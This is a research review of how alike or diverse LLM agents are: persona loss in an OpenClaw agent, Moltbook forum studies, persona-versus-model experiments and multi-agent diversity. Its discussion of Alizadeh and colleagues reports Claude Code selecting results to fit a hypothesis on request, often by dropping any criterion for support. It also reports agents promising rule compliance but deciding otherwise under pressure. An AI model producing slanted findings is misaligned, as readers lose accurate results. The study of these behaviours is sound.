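In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, stopped answering as Paul and began to treat Paul as someone else. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced the problem to software that added the persona to the system prompt only when a session began. On later turns, the software kept the conversation but left out the persona, and the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478.

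Fraile Navarro then deliberately reproduced the fault. When the persona was missing after the first turn, the fault appeared in 37 of 40 sessions following one or more automatic heartbeat checks. It appeared in none of the 20 sessions where the persona was present on every turn. Putting the persona back restored Paul in all ten sessions tested. Conversation could also sustain the persona for a while, since none of 20 sessions lost it immediately after a chat in which the agent had spoken as Paul.

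Some agents without the persona seemed to recover when the user contradicted them. But when asked who they were, only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, and the others identified themselves as Claude. If the same fault affected a thousand agents with different personas, many might fall back on one identity without their owners noticing. Training may not be the only cause of the fallback, because the coding tool's own system prompt was still in place.

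### Thirteen agents on Moltbook

Wilson and colleagues ran thirteen agents on Moltbook in an experiment that gives some idea of how much the persona, model and operating rules each matter. Each agent ran about every 20 minutes, for roughly 400 sessions over a week. A control agent used OpenClaw's default files and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four agents had different personas, four ran on different models, and four had extra operating rules that varied their autonomy and memory.

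| Agent | Words per message | Question marks per 100 sentences | Contrast phrases per 100 sentences | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 92 | 8 | 11 | 8 |
| Persona: Oracle | 9 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Persona: Explainer | 261 | 6 | 11 | 9 |
| Persona: Contrarian | 122 | 23 | 33 | 7 |
| Persona: Mirror | 84 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Model: Claude Opus 4.7 | 216 | 2 | 16 | 5 |
| Model: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 191 | 2 | 20 | 1 |
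| Model: GPT-5.4 | 96 | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| Model: Qwen 3.6 Plus | 144 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Rules: Maverick (free to act, memory) | 89 | 19 | 6 | 8 |
| Rules: Sentinel (cautious, memory) | 85 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Rules: Drifter (free to act, no memory) | 66 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Rules: Ghost (cautious, no memory) | 93 | 5 | 7 | 11 |

Personality is the dominant influence according to the paper's abstract, mainly because average length varied 28-fold across the personas. But the researchers chose extreme personas, and some of the persona files practically specified the result. Oracle's included "One precise sentence beats a paragraph" and "Never ask questions." Explainer's included instructions to give complete answers with examples and to use headings or numbered steps in long ones. Without these two, average length ranges from 84 to 122 words across the remaining personas and the control, compared with 92 to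 216 across the five models. The experiment shows that agents follow instructions about style, but it doesn't show that an ordinary persona matters more than the model.

On communities, the model seems to have mattered at least as much as the persona. The number visited ranged from one to eight across models and from four to nine across personas. Wilson and colleagues nevertheless say that the model had surprisingly little effect, and they credit the default files for the control's wide range. The four agents on other models had the same default persona and rules, yet none visited more than six communities. (The paper's own closing comparison is more cautious than its abstract and says that no layer dominates everywhere.)

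Ghost was instructed to be cautious about joining new communities and to prefer short replies, but it visited more communities than any other agent and wrote the longest messages in its group. Wilson and colleagues suggest that Ghost visited so many because it had no memory and so didn't form habits about where to post. But Drifter also had no memory, and it visited only five communities.

With one agent per condition, chance could explain many of these differences. Four hundred sessions give a good estimate of how one agent behaved, but they don't show how far two identically configured agents would have drifted apart after reading different posts. A second control agent would have given some idea of that drift. The short message that woke the control agent also referred to its personality, unlike the message used for the model group, so the comparison between Gemini and the other four models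 changes both the model and the message.

The measures also capture little about ideas. A contrast phrase could be as mild as "but" or "however", and Oracle's nine words could make the same point as Explainer's 261.

### Moving personas between models

A better way to separate the model's influence from the persona's is to run the same persona on several models. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) did this in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, using 214 simulated forums of 20 to 40 agents each. They built each persona from a real Moltbook agent's name, biography and up to five old posts, then rotated the personas among five small open models.

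A simple classifier that saw only words and fragments of words identified the model behind a post or comment 92% of the time. It was still right 90% of the time for personas absent from its training data. Telltale phrases included "beautifully captures" for GLM-4 and "audit trail" for gpt-oss. A similar classifier, choosing among 43 personas, identified the right one 33% of the time, 14 times the rate expected by chance.

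Roytburg and Ippolito also averaged the writing of each pairing of model and persona, then looked for the most similar other pairing. In 92% of cases, the closest match was the same model with a different persona. The comparison is somewhat biased towards this result, because each pairing had up to 42 possible matches with the same model and at most four with the same persona on a different model.

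The model also affected how much attention an agent received. The same persona got 23% fewer comments per post on Magistral than on gpt-oss. In forums with two models, the model explained 10% of the variation in comments per post and the persona explained 9%. With four models, the figures were 32% and 6%. The researchers attribute the change to mixing more models, but every four-model forum included both gpt-oss, the most popular model, and Magistral, the least popular. Many of the forums with fewer models lacked one or both, so the particular models included probably account for some of the increase.

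*Stable Personas* (2026) appears to show that personas can separate agents on the same model. When simulated people rated their own traits or observers rated them, the persona explained about 90% of the variation in scores and the model explained less than 3%.

The results can both be right because these percentages depend on how different the personas are. Suppose two personas move a score by a points up or down, and two models move it by b points up or down. If nothing else affects the score, the persona's share of the variance is:

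a² ÷ (a² + b²)

If the model's effect, b, is fixed at 10 points, personas that move the score by 30 points account for 90% of the variance, while personas that move it by 5 points account for 20%. A researcher can therefore make persona look more or less important by choosing more or less extreme personas.

The framing of a task can also affect agents' behavior more than their personas do. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) combined ten personas with three stories framing the task. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in how often agents read, talked or ran tests as the persona did. If all the agents on a forum work through the same checklist, it may therefore make them behave more alike, even when their personas are quite different.

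### Repeated runs of one research project

Agents can also differ without any persona, because a long task involves thousands of random draws and each one changes the text that later draws depend on. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents choose the same methods and reach the same findings from run to run.

Alizadeh and colleagues ran Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex, using GPT-5.5, 20 times each with identical prompts and no memory of earlier runs. The agents tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. In an earlier project, 73 teams of human researchers had tested the same hypothesis on the same survey data, and 20 of those teams served as the comparison group for the agents.

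The researchers checked each statistical analysis for 174 possible choices, such as which countries to include. They measured the similarity of two analyses as the number of choices both made, divided by the number at least one made.

| Pairs of analyses | Median similarity |
|---|---|
| Both by Codex | 0.70 |
| Both by Claude Code | About 0.45 |
| Both by human teams | About 0.45 |
| Codex and Claude Code | 0.55 |
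| Codex and human | 0.45 |
| Claude Code and human | 0.38 |

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the human teams' diversity and Claude Code exceeded it. But by this measure, Codex repeated itself far more than the human teams did. It used ordinary linear regression in 95% of its runs and never used logistic regression, while Claude Code used each in 70% of its runs.

Claude Code's variety is also hard to interpret because the similarity figures include pairs of analyses from the same run, and it produced an average of 53 analyses per run, compared with 18 for Codex. Variety within a run can therefore be mistaken for variety between runs. In some respects Claude Code was more uniform than people. Half its runs included an analysis of the same 13 countries, compared with a quarter of the human teams. The two agents' analyses were also more similar to each other than to the human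 teams' analyses.

The conclusions varied much less than the methods. Two of Claude Code's 20 runs and three of Codex's found support for the hypothesis, as did 8 of 72 human teams. Everyone analysed the same data, so this agreement need not come from a shared model.

Alizadeh and colleagues then changed the prompt. When told that they were social scientists who believed the hypothesis, the agents changed some of their methods, but their average estimates hardly changed, and the small changes in their conclusions could be chance. When told to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code found support far more often, in 18 of 20 runs, although its estimates changed little. It often reached that conclusion by leaving out any rule for what would count as support. The same instruction increased the number of Codex runs that found support only from three to five.

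The instruction reversed Claude Code's usual conclusion without making runs with the same prompt differ more. Two runs with the same prompt, whether original or new, would agree on the conclusion 82% of the time (0.1² + 0.9²), while one run with each prompt would agree only 18% of the time. Instructions can therefore separate copies of a model very effectively, but only if the copies get different instructions. Here, the copies differed because one was asked for a particular answer, which adds no independent evidence.

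### Does an agent's identity lie in its model or its context?

People mean different things when they call two agents the same. The forum post *different senses in which two ais can be the same* distinguishes sharing weights (a model's parameters), having similar context and having the same training incentives. For example, two AI debaters and their AI judge may share the same weights, but training rewards them for different things.

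The case for context starts from the fact that the agents share a model. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out the philosopher David Chalmers's reasons for not treating the model as the individual. A model is an abstract function, it doesn't change during a conversation as a participant would, and it behaves too differently across contexts for any single character to fit it. Whatever distinguishes one agent from another over time must then lie in its files and history. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes Ada, an agent built on this principle, whose identity consists entirely of text that its software adds to the prompt.

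In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) let 50 agents on one Qwen model talk freely on three simulated platforms, then swapped personas or memories between agents. Either swap moved an agent's measured behaviour about 60% of the way towards its swap partner's, and swapping memories had slightly more effect than swapping personas. The two effects probably overlap, because each agent wrote its memories while using its persona.

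However, a persona may change what an agent does without changing its dispositions. An agent that posts recipes all day and one that reviews contracts may have the same dispositions and be following different requests. Those shared dispositions would show when an instruction conflicted with the model's training, and both agents might refuse at the same point. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pretraining as teaching a model to simulate many characters, and post-training as bringing out and refining one of them, the Assistant. On this account, users are dealing with that trained character.

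Training may also limit which characters a prompt can produce. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) examined the internal activity of three models as they played hundreds of roles. Between 4 and 19 dimensions accounted for 70% of the differences between roles, and the main dimensions were nearly the same in the one base model tested. A persona file would then set a position in a space that training had already defined. That space could still be large, since even four dimensions with ten distinguishable levels each would allow 10,000 positions.

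Some philosophers take a position between the two. Beckmann and Butlin defend the view that the individual is the model as it runs in a single conversation. They point out that each step draws on stored internal results from every earlier token as well as the transcript, in reply to the objection that only a transcript connects one step to the next. Chalmers prefers to count the whole conversation as one individual, even if the service switches models partway through. Beckmann and Butlin also propose two views that give the persona a role, and they accept that there may not be one clearly correct answer.

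Someone who needs independent opinions can leave this question open. Identical twins are two people, but they can still inherit the same illness.

### Which traits move and which persist?

Context easily changes how much an agent writes, its tone, how readily it asks questions and how it describes itself. But Alisch and colleagues found limits to this effect, even on manner. They measured the model's internal activity while agents wrote, and found that personality predicted an agent's average level for 199 of 241 traits but only 2 of 11 emotions.

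Habits are more likely to persist when the instructions don't mention them. Small word choices still revealed the model after Roytburg and Ippolito changed the persona, and one-word answers similarly revealed it in Parikh's tests. In Ballestero and colleagues' games, copies of a model with short personas were still worse than people at choosing differently from one another.

How an agent acts under pressure may depend on its model even when what it says does not. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, gave three open models the same persona, which treated rules as non-negotiable, and the same memories of resisting pressure to break them. In 5,760 runs across 12 regulated fields, they asked each agent how it would handle such pressure, gave it a decision to make and then pushed back.

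Agents on all three models promised to comply with the rules, but their decisions under pressure differed significantly between some pairs of models and not between others. The persona and memories greatly improved compliance on one model and made almost no difference on the other two, so the same persona and memories may change how an agent behaves on one model but only what it says on another.

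## How much of the sameness on agent forums comes from shared models?

Within days of Moltbook's launch, observers noticed that its agents kept returning to the same few subjects, especially their own memory, identity and consciousness. The agents had thousands of different owners, so a shared model was an obvious possible explanation. But people who study the forum can only read what the agents post, and can't test this explanation by swapping personas and models as experimenters do.

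### What observers saw

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers Moltbook's first three and a half days, when 6,159 agents wrote 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. About 10% of messages mentioned memory, 6% mentioned consciousness, and 9.4% contained "my human", the phrase agents use for their owners. Among the messages left after removing duplicates, 68.1% contained at least one word from a list about identity and the self.

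The 68.1% overstates how much agents wrote about themselves, because the list includes "think", "feel", "being" and "experience". A comment saying "I think the server is down" would count. Holtz also didn't apply the list to human posts, so there is no comparable figure for an ordinary forum. The counts of single terms are more convincing, but they include duplicates, so a few messages copied many times could have raised them.

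Agents also relied unusually heavily on their most common words. In ordinary English, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ rank^α, with α close to 1, so the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common one. Holtz estimated an α of 1.70 for Moltbook, which would make the tenth word only about a fiftieth as frequent as the first.

Some of this steepness probably comes from spam, because Holtz fitted the curve to every message, including duplicates. Exact duplicates made up 34.1% of all messages, and seven templates, including advertisements for a cryptocurrency, accounted for 16.1%. The remaining messages had little wording in common. On average, only 4.1% of the words used in either of two randomly chosen messages appeared in both.

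A shared model is a poor explanation for the duplicate messages. Agents with different prompts that sample a long message token by token will almost never produce the same one, so a script or direct copying is much more likely. A shared model is a better explanation for shared themes, since agents running it can tend towards the same subjects while wording their messages differently.

### Uniform communities and recognisable agents

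Goyal and colleagues compared five Moltbook communities with the Reddit communities of the same names over Moltbook's first two weeks. The communities were for consciousness, philosophy, technology, trading and "offmychest", where people confide personal troubles. They trained one simple classifier to identify a text's community from its words, and another to identify which of 50 authors wrote it.

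| | Moltbook | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Right community, all authors | 60.3% | 74.1% |
| Right community, only authors active in one | 80.2% | 73.5% |
| Right author out of 50 | 89.6% | 45.8% |
| Right author out of 50, from eight features of style | 48.6% | 14.7% |

Goyal and colleagues conclude that Moltbook's communities appear alike in the first row mainly because the same agents write in many of them. Of the agents, 33.8% wrote in two or more of the five communities, compared with 0.5% of the Reddit users. When the researchers kept only authors who wrote in a single community, Moltbook's communities became easier to tell apart than Reddit's. The overlap between the communities' 200 most distinctive words fell from 0.34 to 0.19 on Moltbook and rose from 0.22 to 0.25 on Reddit.

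This also explains how uniform communities can consist of recognisable agents. If the same agents post in every community and each keeps to one style, readers can learn to recognise the agents but can't tell which community a set of posts came from. Agents on Moltbook did tend to keep to one style, since the length of an agent's texts varied 36% less than the length of a Reddit user's.

The rise to 80.2% may exaggerate how distinct the communities were, though. Goyal and colleagues trained the classifier on four fifths of the texts and tested it on the rest, and they don't mention keeping all of an author's texts in the same set. If an agent writes only about trading, a classifier that recognises the agent's style will identify the right community regardless of the text's content. This shortcut is much less useful for agents that write in every community. It also helps less on Reddit, where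 each person writes less and is harder to recognise.

Posting volume affects the results for authors too. The average agent wrote 14.8 texts, compared with 2.3 for the average Reddit user, and the busiest 1% of agents wrote 47.7% of everything. More text per author makes authors easier to learn. When Goyal and colleagues gave the classifier only ten texts from each author, its accuracy fell to 80.0% on Moltbook and 30.4% on Reddit, so the gap between the platforms didn't close. (A second run in their appendix gives 75.2% and 33.4%.)

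Even with equal samples, every version of the test used only the 50 most active authors on each platform, and on Moltbook these may include accounts that post one template over and over. When the researchers plotted the authors' styles, most agents fell into a tight cluster, with a minority scattered far away. The 89.6% therefore describes an unusual group, and typical agents may be much harder to tell apart.

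None of these results shows whether the agents shared a model. Agents running on the same model can be easy to recognise if their personas differ enough, as in Wilson and colleagues' experiment. Communities can also look similar because the same agents write in all of them, whichever models they use.

Agents on quite different models might discuss consciousness alike because the models were trained on the same books and articles. In a further test, Goyal and colleagues compared the contexts in which agents and people used 15 key terms from each subject. Agents and people used the terms in nearly the same way in the consciousness communities, where the average distance was 0.077, compared with 0.345 in offmychest. The researchers suggest that this is because models were trained on a great deal of philosophy of mind.

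### Did the agents grow more alike?

If agents on a forum become alike by influencing one another, they should become more alike as they interact. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for this in 290,251 posts written up to February 8. They converted each post to an embedding and averaged the embeddings for each day. After the first few days, the daily averages were almost identical (similarity close to 1), but the average similarity between individual posts stayed low.

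The stable average is weaker evidence of a settled community than it appears, because averages of many posts are stable even when the posts have little in common. Suppose that two random posts have an average similarity of s and that the mix of posts never changes. The average of N posts will then have a similarity to the long-run average of about:

√(s ÷ [s + (1 − s) ÷ N])

Holtz counted one post on January 27, 44 on January 28 and about 7,400 on January 30. If s is 0.1, the formula gives similarities of 0.32, 0.91 and 0.999 for those days. So the daily average would seem to settle within days just because the number of posts grew, even if the agents wrote about the same mix of subjects throughout.

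Much else on the forum kept changing. New phrases appeared and old ones disappeared at a steady rate, and the most influential accounts changed from day to day. Posts grew closer in meaning to their nearest neighbours only briefly, early on. If the agents had been converging on a few subjects, that similarity would have kept increasing.

Li and colleagues then looked for changes in individual agents in three ways:

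- **Over time.** They compared the earlier and later halves of each agent's posts, using agents with at least ten. The halves differed only modestly, the agents didn't move in a common direction, and they were as likely to move away from the forum's average as towards it.
- **After votes.** They checked whether an agent's next posts moved towards its most popular recent posts and away from its least popular ones. The result was almost the same when they shuffled the votes at random.
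- **After comments.** They compared an agent's posts before and after it commented on another agent's post. Its later posts moved no closer to that post than to a random post from the same day.

These results fit a common cause, such as a shared model. If contact didn't make the agents more alike, most of their similarity must have been there when they arrived. But agents arrive with more than a model. An agent's behavior would be just as steady if its owner never edited its persona file, or if it followed the same checklist at every visit. Li and colleagues attribute each agent's behavior over time to its "underlying model or initial prompt", and their tests can't separate the two.

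The tests could also have missed some influence. They measured lasting changes in an agent's own posts, so they would miss a phrase that the agent used only briefly or only in comments. Agents also read many posts without commenting on them, possibly including the random posts used for comparison, which may therefore have influenced them too. Li and colleagues also removed posts that appeared more than 1,000 times, which makes sense for measuring variety but discards the most blatant copying.

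At least one word did spread. In *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026) report that more than 521 agents in over 80 communities used "crustafarian", a term for followers of a religion that agents founded on the forum. Agents probably learned such a specific word from one another's posts, or from owners who had seen it, rather than from their models' training. But those agents made up only about 0.3% of the roughly 170,000 registered accounts in the study.

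Lin and colleagues also found that the typical word's pattern of use changed about twice as much from week to week on Moltbook as on Reddit. The size of a word's change in one week helped predict its change in the next on Reddit (average correlation 0.313), but the correlation on Moltbook was 0.167, which they couldn't distinguish from the result of shuffling the weeks. They suggest that agents keep generating text from fixed models instead of building up shared conventions.

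This explanation is plausible, but it assumes that agents don't remember earlier visits, and OpenClaw agents can store notes in files. Age is also a problem, because a Reddit community in its first eight weeks had a correlation of only 0.082, which was lower than Moltbook's but did differ from the shuffled result.

Influence between agents may be stronger on other platforms. On Chirper.ai, an older social network for agents, agents' posts resembled their written backstories less over time, according to *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026). The paper also reports evidence consistent with agents influencing their neighbours. The drift alone is not strong evidence of influence, because an agent could drift from its backstory even if others had no effect on it.

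### Six months of Moltbook

*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) is the longest comparison so far, covering January to July 2026. It uses embeddings of post titles to compare 3.25 million Moltbook posts with Reddit posts from the first half of 2008, when Reddit had just begun to let users create communities.

| | Moltbook | Reddit in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
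| Average distance between two communities | 0.615 | 0.662 |
| Average distance between a community's posts and its name | 0.552 | 0.461 |
| Similarity of communities with many commenters in common | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| The same, with communities grouped at random | 0.347 | 0.344 |

Moltbook's communities were somewhat more alike than Reddit's, and the posts within each community also tended to be more similar. Over the six months, the communities became less distinct, and their posts had less and less to do with the communities' names. Reddit users who commented in several communities mostly chose related ones, while the agents' choices depended much less on subject.

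Agents that post much the same thing in every community would produce this pattern. Di Ciocco and colleagues don't repeat the analysis with only agents active in a single community, so shared authorship could explain part of the difference, as it did in Goyal and colleagues' data. Possible explanations for the decline over time include influence between agents, a change in which agents stayed, and a growing share of spam.

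Di Ciocco and colleagues found that agents concentrated their comments in fewer communities than Reddit users did, while Goyal and colleagues found that agents were far more likely to write in several. These findings can both be true, because an agent that writes 95 comments in one community and five in others is highly concentrated but still counts as active in several. Moltbook's catch-all community, "general", received 67.8% of the posts in Holtz's data and was not one of the five communities in Goyal and colleagues' study.

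### Do isolated agents raise the same themes?

If a model writes about consciousness when it runs alone, it can't have picked up the topic from other agents. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) tested models in isolation before Moltbook existed. Szeider gave six models a memory, a way to message a human operator and no task, then ran each model three times, for ten cycles per run. The table shows how many runs each model spent mainly on projects, on experiments about its own thinking, or on theories of its own nature.

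| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Theories of its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Agents wrote about themselves in all six Claude runs and in none of the six runs on OpenAI's models. One o3 agent spent its time designing an algorithm based on ant colonies. Since every agent received the same instructions, the contrast is good evidence that models differ in how readily they write about themselves.

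However, the instructions probably encouraged the theme. They described the agent as autonomous and told it that it existed in cycles, could do what it wanted, and would keep its memories. A plainer prompt might have produced less introspection from every model. Szeider also used low temperatures, from 0 to 0.2, for the models whose temperature the paper lists, so three similar runs of one model are weaker evidence than three independent runs would be.

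Anthropic had described a stronger version of the habit in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025. When two copies of Claude talked with no task, 90% to 100% of the conversations soon turned to consciousness or the nature of the copies' existence. Many then moved to mutual gratitude and spiritual language. The copies had no Moltbook files and no owners with something to promote, so Claude can evidently raise the theme without them. But each copy was reading the other's messages, which may have taken the conversation further than either would have gone alone.

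Other experiments measure how much contact between agents adds to the sameness. In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, Usman and Williamson (2026) had groups of 12 agents write short posts about platform policies for six rounds. Every agent in a group ran on the same model but had its own persona. Some groups saw only the topic, while others also saw five posts from the previous round, ranked by the agents' likes.

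By the last round, agents that had read one another's posts used very slightly more similar words than isolated agents did. The increase was 0.008 for four small models and 0.011 for three larger ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was too consistent to be chance, though one model showed a slight decrease. Calculating its share of the total similarity would also require knowing how similar the isolated agents' posts were. The agents wrote about subjects such as political advertising, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly a theme such as consciousness would spread.

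Isolated agents can be a misleading control if they write less than interacting agents, because an agent's own earlier text is part of its prompt and can change what it writes next. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) addresses this by having isolated copies reason and write privately in each round, and comparing them with groups of eight copies that interact for 30 rounds. Moltbook has no comparable control, because nobody has run the same agents with and without access to the forum.

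### What else the agents had in common

Default files are the most obvious alternative to shared models as an explanation for the sameness. OpenClaw's lines about waking up fresh and becoming someone give an agent a reason to write about memory and identity, whichever model it runs on. The phrase "my human" could have a similar source. If an instruction file calls the owner "your human", the agent only has to change the pronoun.

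Moltbook's skill file and scheduled checklist also reach agents with customised personas. An agent that is prompted every half hour to check a forum and perhaps post something often has no news to report, and its own situation is one of the few subjects it can always write about. The forum also encourages this subject by admitting only AI agents. People on a forum for new parents write mostly about babies, but that isn't evidence that they think alike in general.

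Human owners can also make agents' posts similar, since many owners may want the same things. Some may have told their agents to promote a cryptocurrency, or to write about consciousness because such posts drew attention. Goyal and colleagues cite *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), which found that only a minority of active agents were autonomous. If many owners had read the same news story about robots discussing philosophy, their agents could write similar posts even if they ran on different models.

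Bulk accounts distort any measure that counts messages instead of agents. In Li and colleagues' data, the ten busiest accounts wrote about 766,000 of the 1.84 million comments, or 42%. The busiest account wrote more than 166,000 in about 12 days. An agent that woke every half hour would have had to write almost 300 comments each time, so a script probably produced them. Goyal and colleagues checked for this problem by limiting how many texts each author contributed, and most of the language differences between Moltbook and Reddit remained.

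### What share belongs to the model?

To measure how much shared models contribute to the sameness, researchers would need to know which model each agent runs on, but the public data don't record it. Lin and colleagues tried to infer it by searching the introductions of 10,465 agents for model names. They found Claude in 1,014, Gemini in 82, MiniMax in 63, Llama in 62, GPT in 35 and other models in 34. Another 2,359 agents mentioned only OpenClaw, which can run on any of these.

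Claude therefore accounts for 79% of the agents that named a model. If all of Moltbook had the same mix, two agents picked at random would run on models from the same family about 63% of the time. Together with Szeider's results, that would make Claude a strong candidate for the source of the identity theme.

However, the sample is too unusual to support this conclusion. The agents that named a model make up less than 1% of those registered, and agents that like to discuss what they are may be especially likely to name one. The search terms also included "Sonnet" and "Haiku", which are kinds of poem as well as Claude models, so the search could have counted an agent that introduced itself in verse as Claude.

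Researchers might be able to recover some of the missing information by questioning the agents. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that does this and a classifier that reads the conversations. The classifier identifies the family and size of the other agent's model 98% of the time. A related method was less reliable on models it hadn't been trained on, scoring 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Getting answers on Moltbook may also be difficult. When Li and colleagues published 45 posts asking agents to recommend accounts or posts, only 15 received any comments.

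The data can't yet show what percentage of the sameness comes from shared models. Shared models probably explain little of the exact duplication, which made up about a third of messages in the first days. Much of the blurring between communities comes from agents that post everywhere. Shared models most likely matter for the themes of memory and consciousness, since some models produce them in isolation, but the default files also encourage these themes.

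Even a complete record of models might not give a single answer, because the causes can strengthen one another. Suppose that agents write about memory in the following shares of their posts:

| | Model with little interest in itself | Model that tends to write about itself |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction file | 5% | 15% |
| File that mentions waking without memories | 10% | 60% |

The model and the file together raise the share from 5% to 60%, an increase of 55 percentage points. If the model changes first, it adds 10 points and the file adds the other 45, so the model seems to account for 18% of the increase. If the file changes first, it adds 5 points and the model adds the other 50, so the model seems to account for 91%. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because 40 of the points appear only when the model and the file occur together.

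## What makes a population of similar agents more diverse?

Suppose a shopkeeper asks ten agents why sales have dropped. If they all blame high prices in different words, only their wording is varied. If they offer several explanations, their ideas are varied too, but all ten may still have missed the true cause, which is the roadworks outside. The shopkeeper also needs their errors to be less correlated, so that when one agent misses the cause, another has a good chance of finding it.

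A remedy can achieve one of these aims without the others. In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, for example, asking for unconventional programs hardly changed whether they failed together. Most researchers who test remedies measure how varied the ideas are, usually with embeddings, and few check how varied the errors are.

### How a group's structure affects its ideas

In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied the variety of ideas that small groups of agents produced. Each group discussed a topic in AI research for several rounds and then wrote a research proposal. Each kind of group produced 1,000 proposals, from 50 separate discussions on each of 20 topics. In the main tests, all the agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.

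The main measure was the Vendi score, which estimates how many completely different texts would be as varied as the collection. It starts from a table of the similarity between every pair of n texts. Dividing the table by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues, λ, add up to one and show how the variation is spread over independent directions. The score is:

exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

For two texts with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Identical texts score 1 and completely unrelated texts score 2. At a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is 1.38.

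The score depends on how similar the proposals are, so it can be much lower than the number of different ideas. Fifty proposals with a similarity of 0.8 between every pair would score only about 3.5, even if each contained a different idea. Twenty-five such proposals would score 3.0, so comparing collections of different sizes can mislead. But the score does track human judgement. When five doctoral students in AI compared pairs of proposal sets, the score matched the majority's choice 87% of the time.

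The table shows the scores for all 1,000 proposals from each kind of group, and the ratings out of 10 that DeepSeek-V3 gave to 60 proposals from each kind.

| Group | Vendi score | Overall quality | Novelty | Workability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year doctoral students | 8.08 | 7.88 | 6.48 | 7.95 |
| A leader and collaborators | 6.93 | 8.03 | 7.08 | 6.43 |
| Mixed seniority | 6.08 | 8.32 | 7.92 | 6.43 |
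| Senior researchers without set roles | 5.57 | 7.95 | 6.75 | 7.03 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 8.50 | 8.02 | 6.42 |

The students' proposals were the most varied as a collection but had the lowest ratings for novelty, while the experts' proposals were the least varied and had the highest ratings. As in the creativity tests, answers can each be original and still resemble one another.

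Chen and colleagues conclude that authority suppresses diversity, but the groups with a leader came second in this table. Scores within each topic are a better test of whether separate groups have the same idea, because scores over all 20 topics partly reflect how different the topics are. The within-topic scores support the conclusion more clearly. In a test with 6,000 proposals, groups with a leader scored 18% to 26% lower than groups without set roles at each of three temperatures. The leader gave each collaborator a direction, and the collaborators mostly kept to it. They opened with phrases such as "Building on" in about 61% of sessions and with disagreement in fewer than 1%.

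When only the personas changed in groups of equals, groups of senior researchers scored slightly higher for diversity within topics than groups of junior ones (3.02 against 2.89), so the label "student" doesn't seem to be what makes a group varied.

Enlarging the group from three agents to seven raised the average score within a topic slightly, from 3.09 to 3.32. Every score came from 50 proposals, however many agents wrote each one, so there was little reason to expect it to grow in proportion to the group. Chen and colleagues nevertheless divide the score by the number of agents and describe the result as a steep fall in efficiency, from 1.03 to 0.47.

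### Writing before reading

Chen and colleagues recommend limiting social influence by having agents write down their ideas before they see anyone else's, because this produced the most varied contributions at the start of a discussion. But among senior researchers without set roles, groups that wrote blind first ended with less varied proposals, scoring 2.67 within topics compared with 3.13 for groups that saw the whole conversation from the beginning. The difference went the same way in all 20 topics. Among students, blind writing made almost no difference.

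This may be because blind writing removes the agents' influence on each other but not the influence of their shared model. If every agent starts with the idea the model is most likely to produce, separate groups will tend to start with the same idea. Reading another agent's contribution may at least push an agent towards a different one.

### Mixing models in a discussion

Chen and colleagues also tried groups in which one agent used DeepSeek-V3, one used GPT-4o and one used Claude Sonnet 4. The table compares the within-topic Vendi scores of these mixed groups with those of groups that used only DeepSeek-V3.

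| Group | DeepSeek-V3 only | Three models | Test of the three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts from different fields | 2.20 | 2.94 | 5 topics, 25 discussions each |
| A leader and collaborators | 2.29 | 2.62 | 5 topics, 25 discussions each |
| Students | 2.76 | 2.64 | 5 topics, 25 discussions each |
| Students, larger test | 2.76 | 3.40 | 20 topics, 50 discussions each |

The researchers conclude from the smaller test that mixing models helps groups with authority figures but not groups of students. The larger test contradicts the conclusion about students, because mixing raised their score by 24% and did so in 19 of the 20 topics. The smaller test probably underestimated the benefit of mixing, because it compared 25 proposals per topic from mixed groups with 50 from unmixed groups. Under the scoring formula, a collection half the size could easily score 10% to 15% lower even if its proposals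 were just as similar to one another.

The evidence that mixing models increased the variety of ideas is therefore fairly good, but it isn't clear why mixing them had this effect. Chen and colleagues didn't test groups made up entirely of GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 agents. One of those models may produce more varied proposals than DeepSeek-V3, in which case switching every agent to it might have worked as well. They also don't report quality ratings for the mixed groups. Some of the single-model scores are uncertain, because the paper gives 3.09 for groups without set roles in one place and implies about 1.66 in another.

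### Conversations that never leave home

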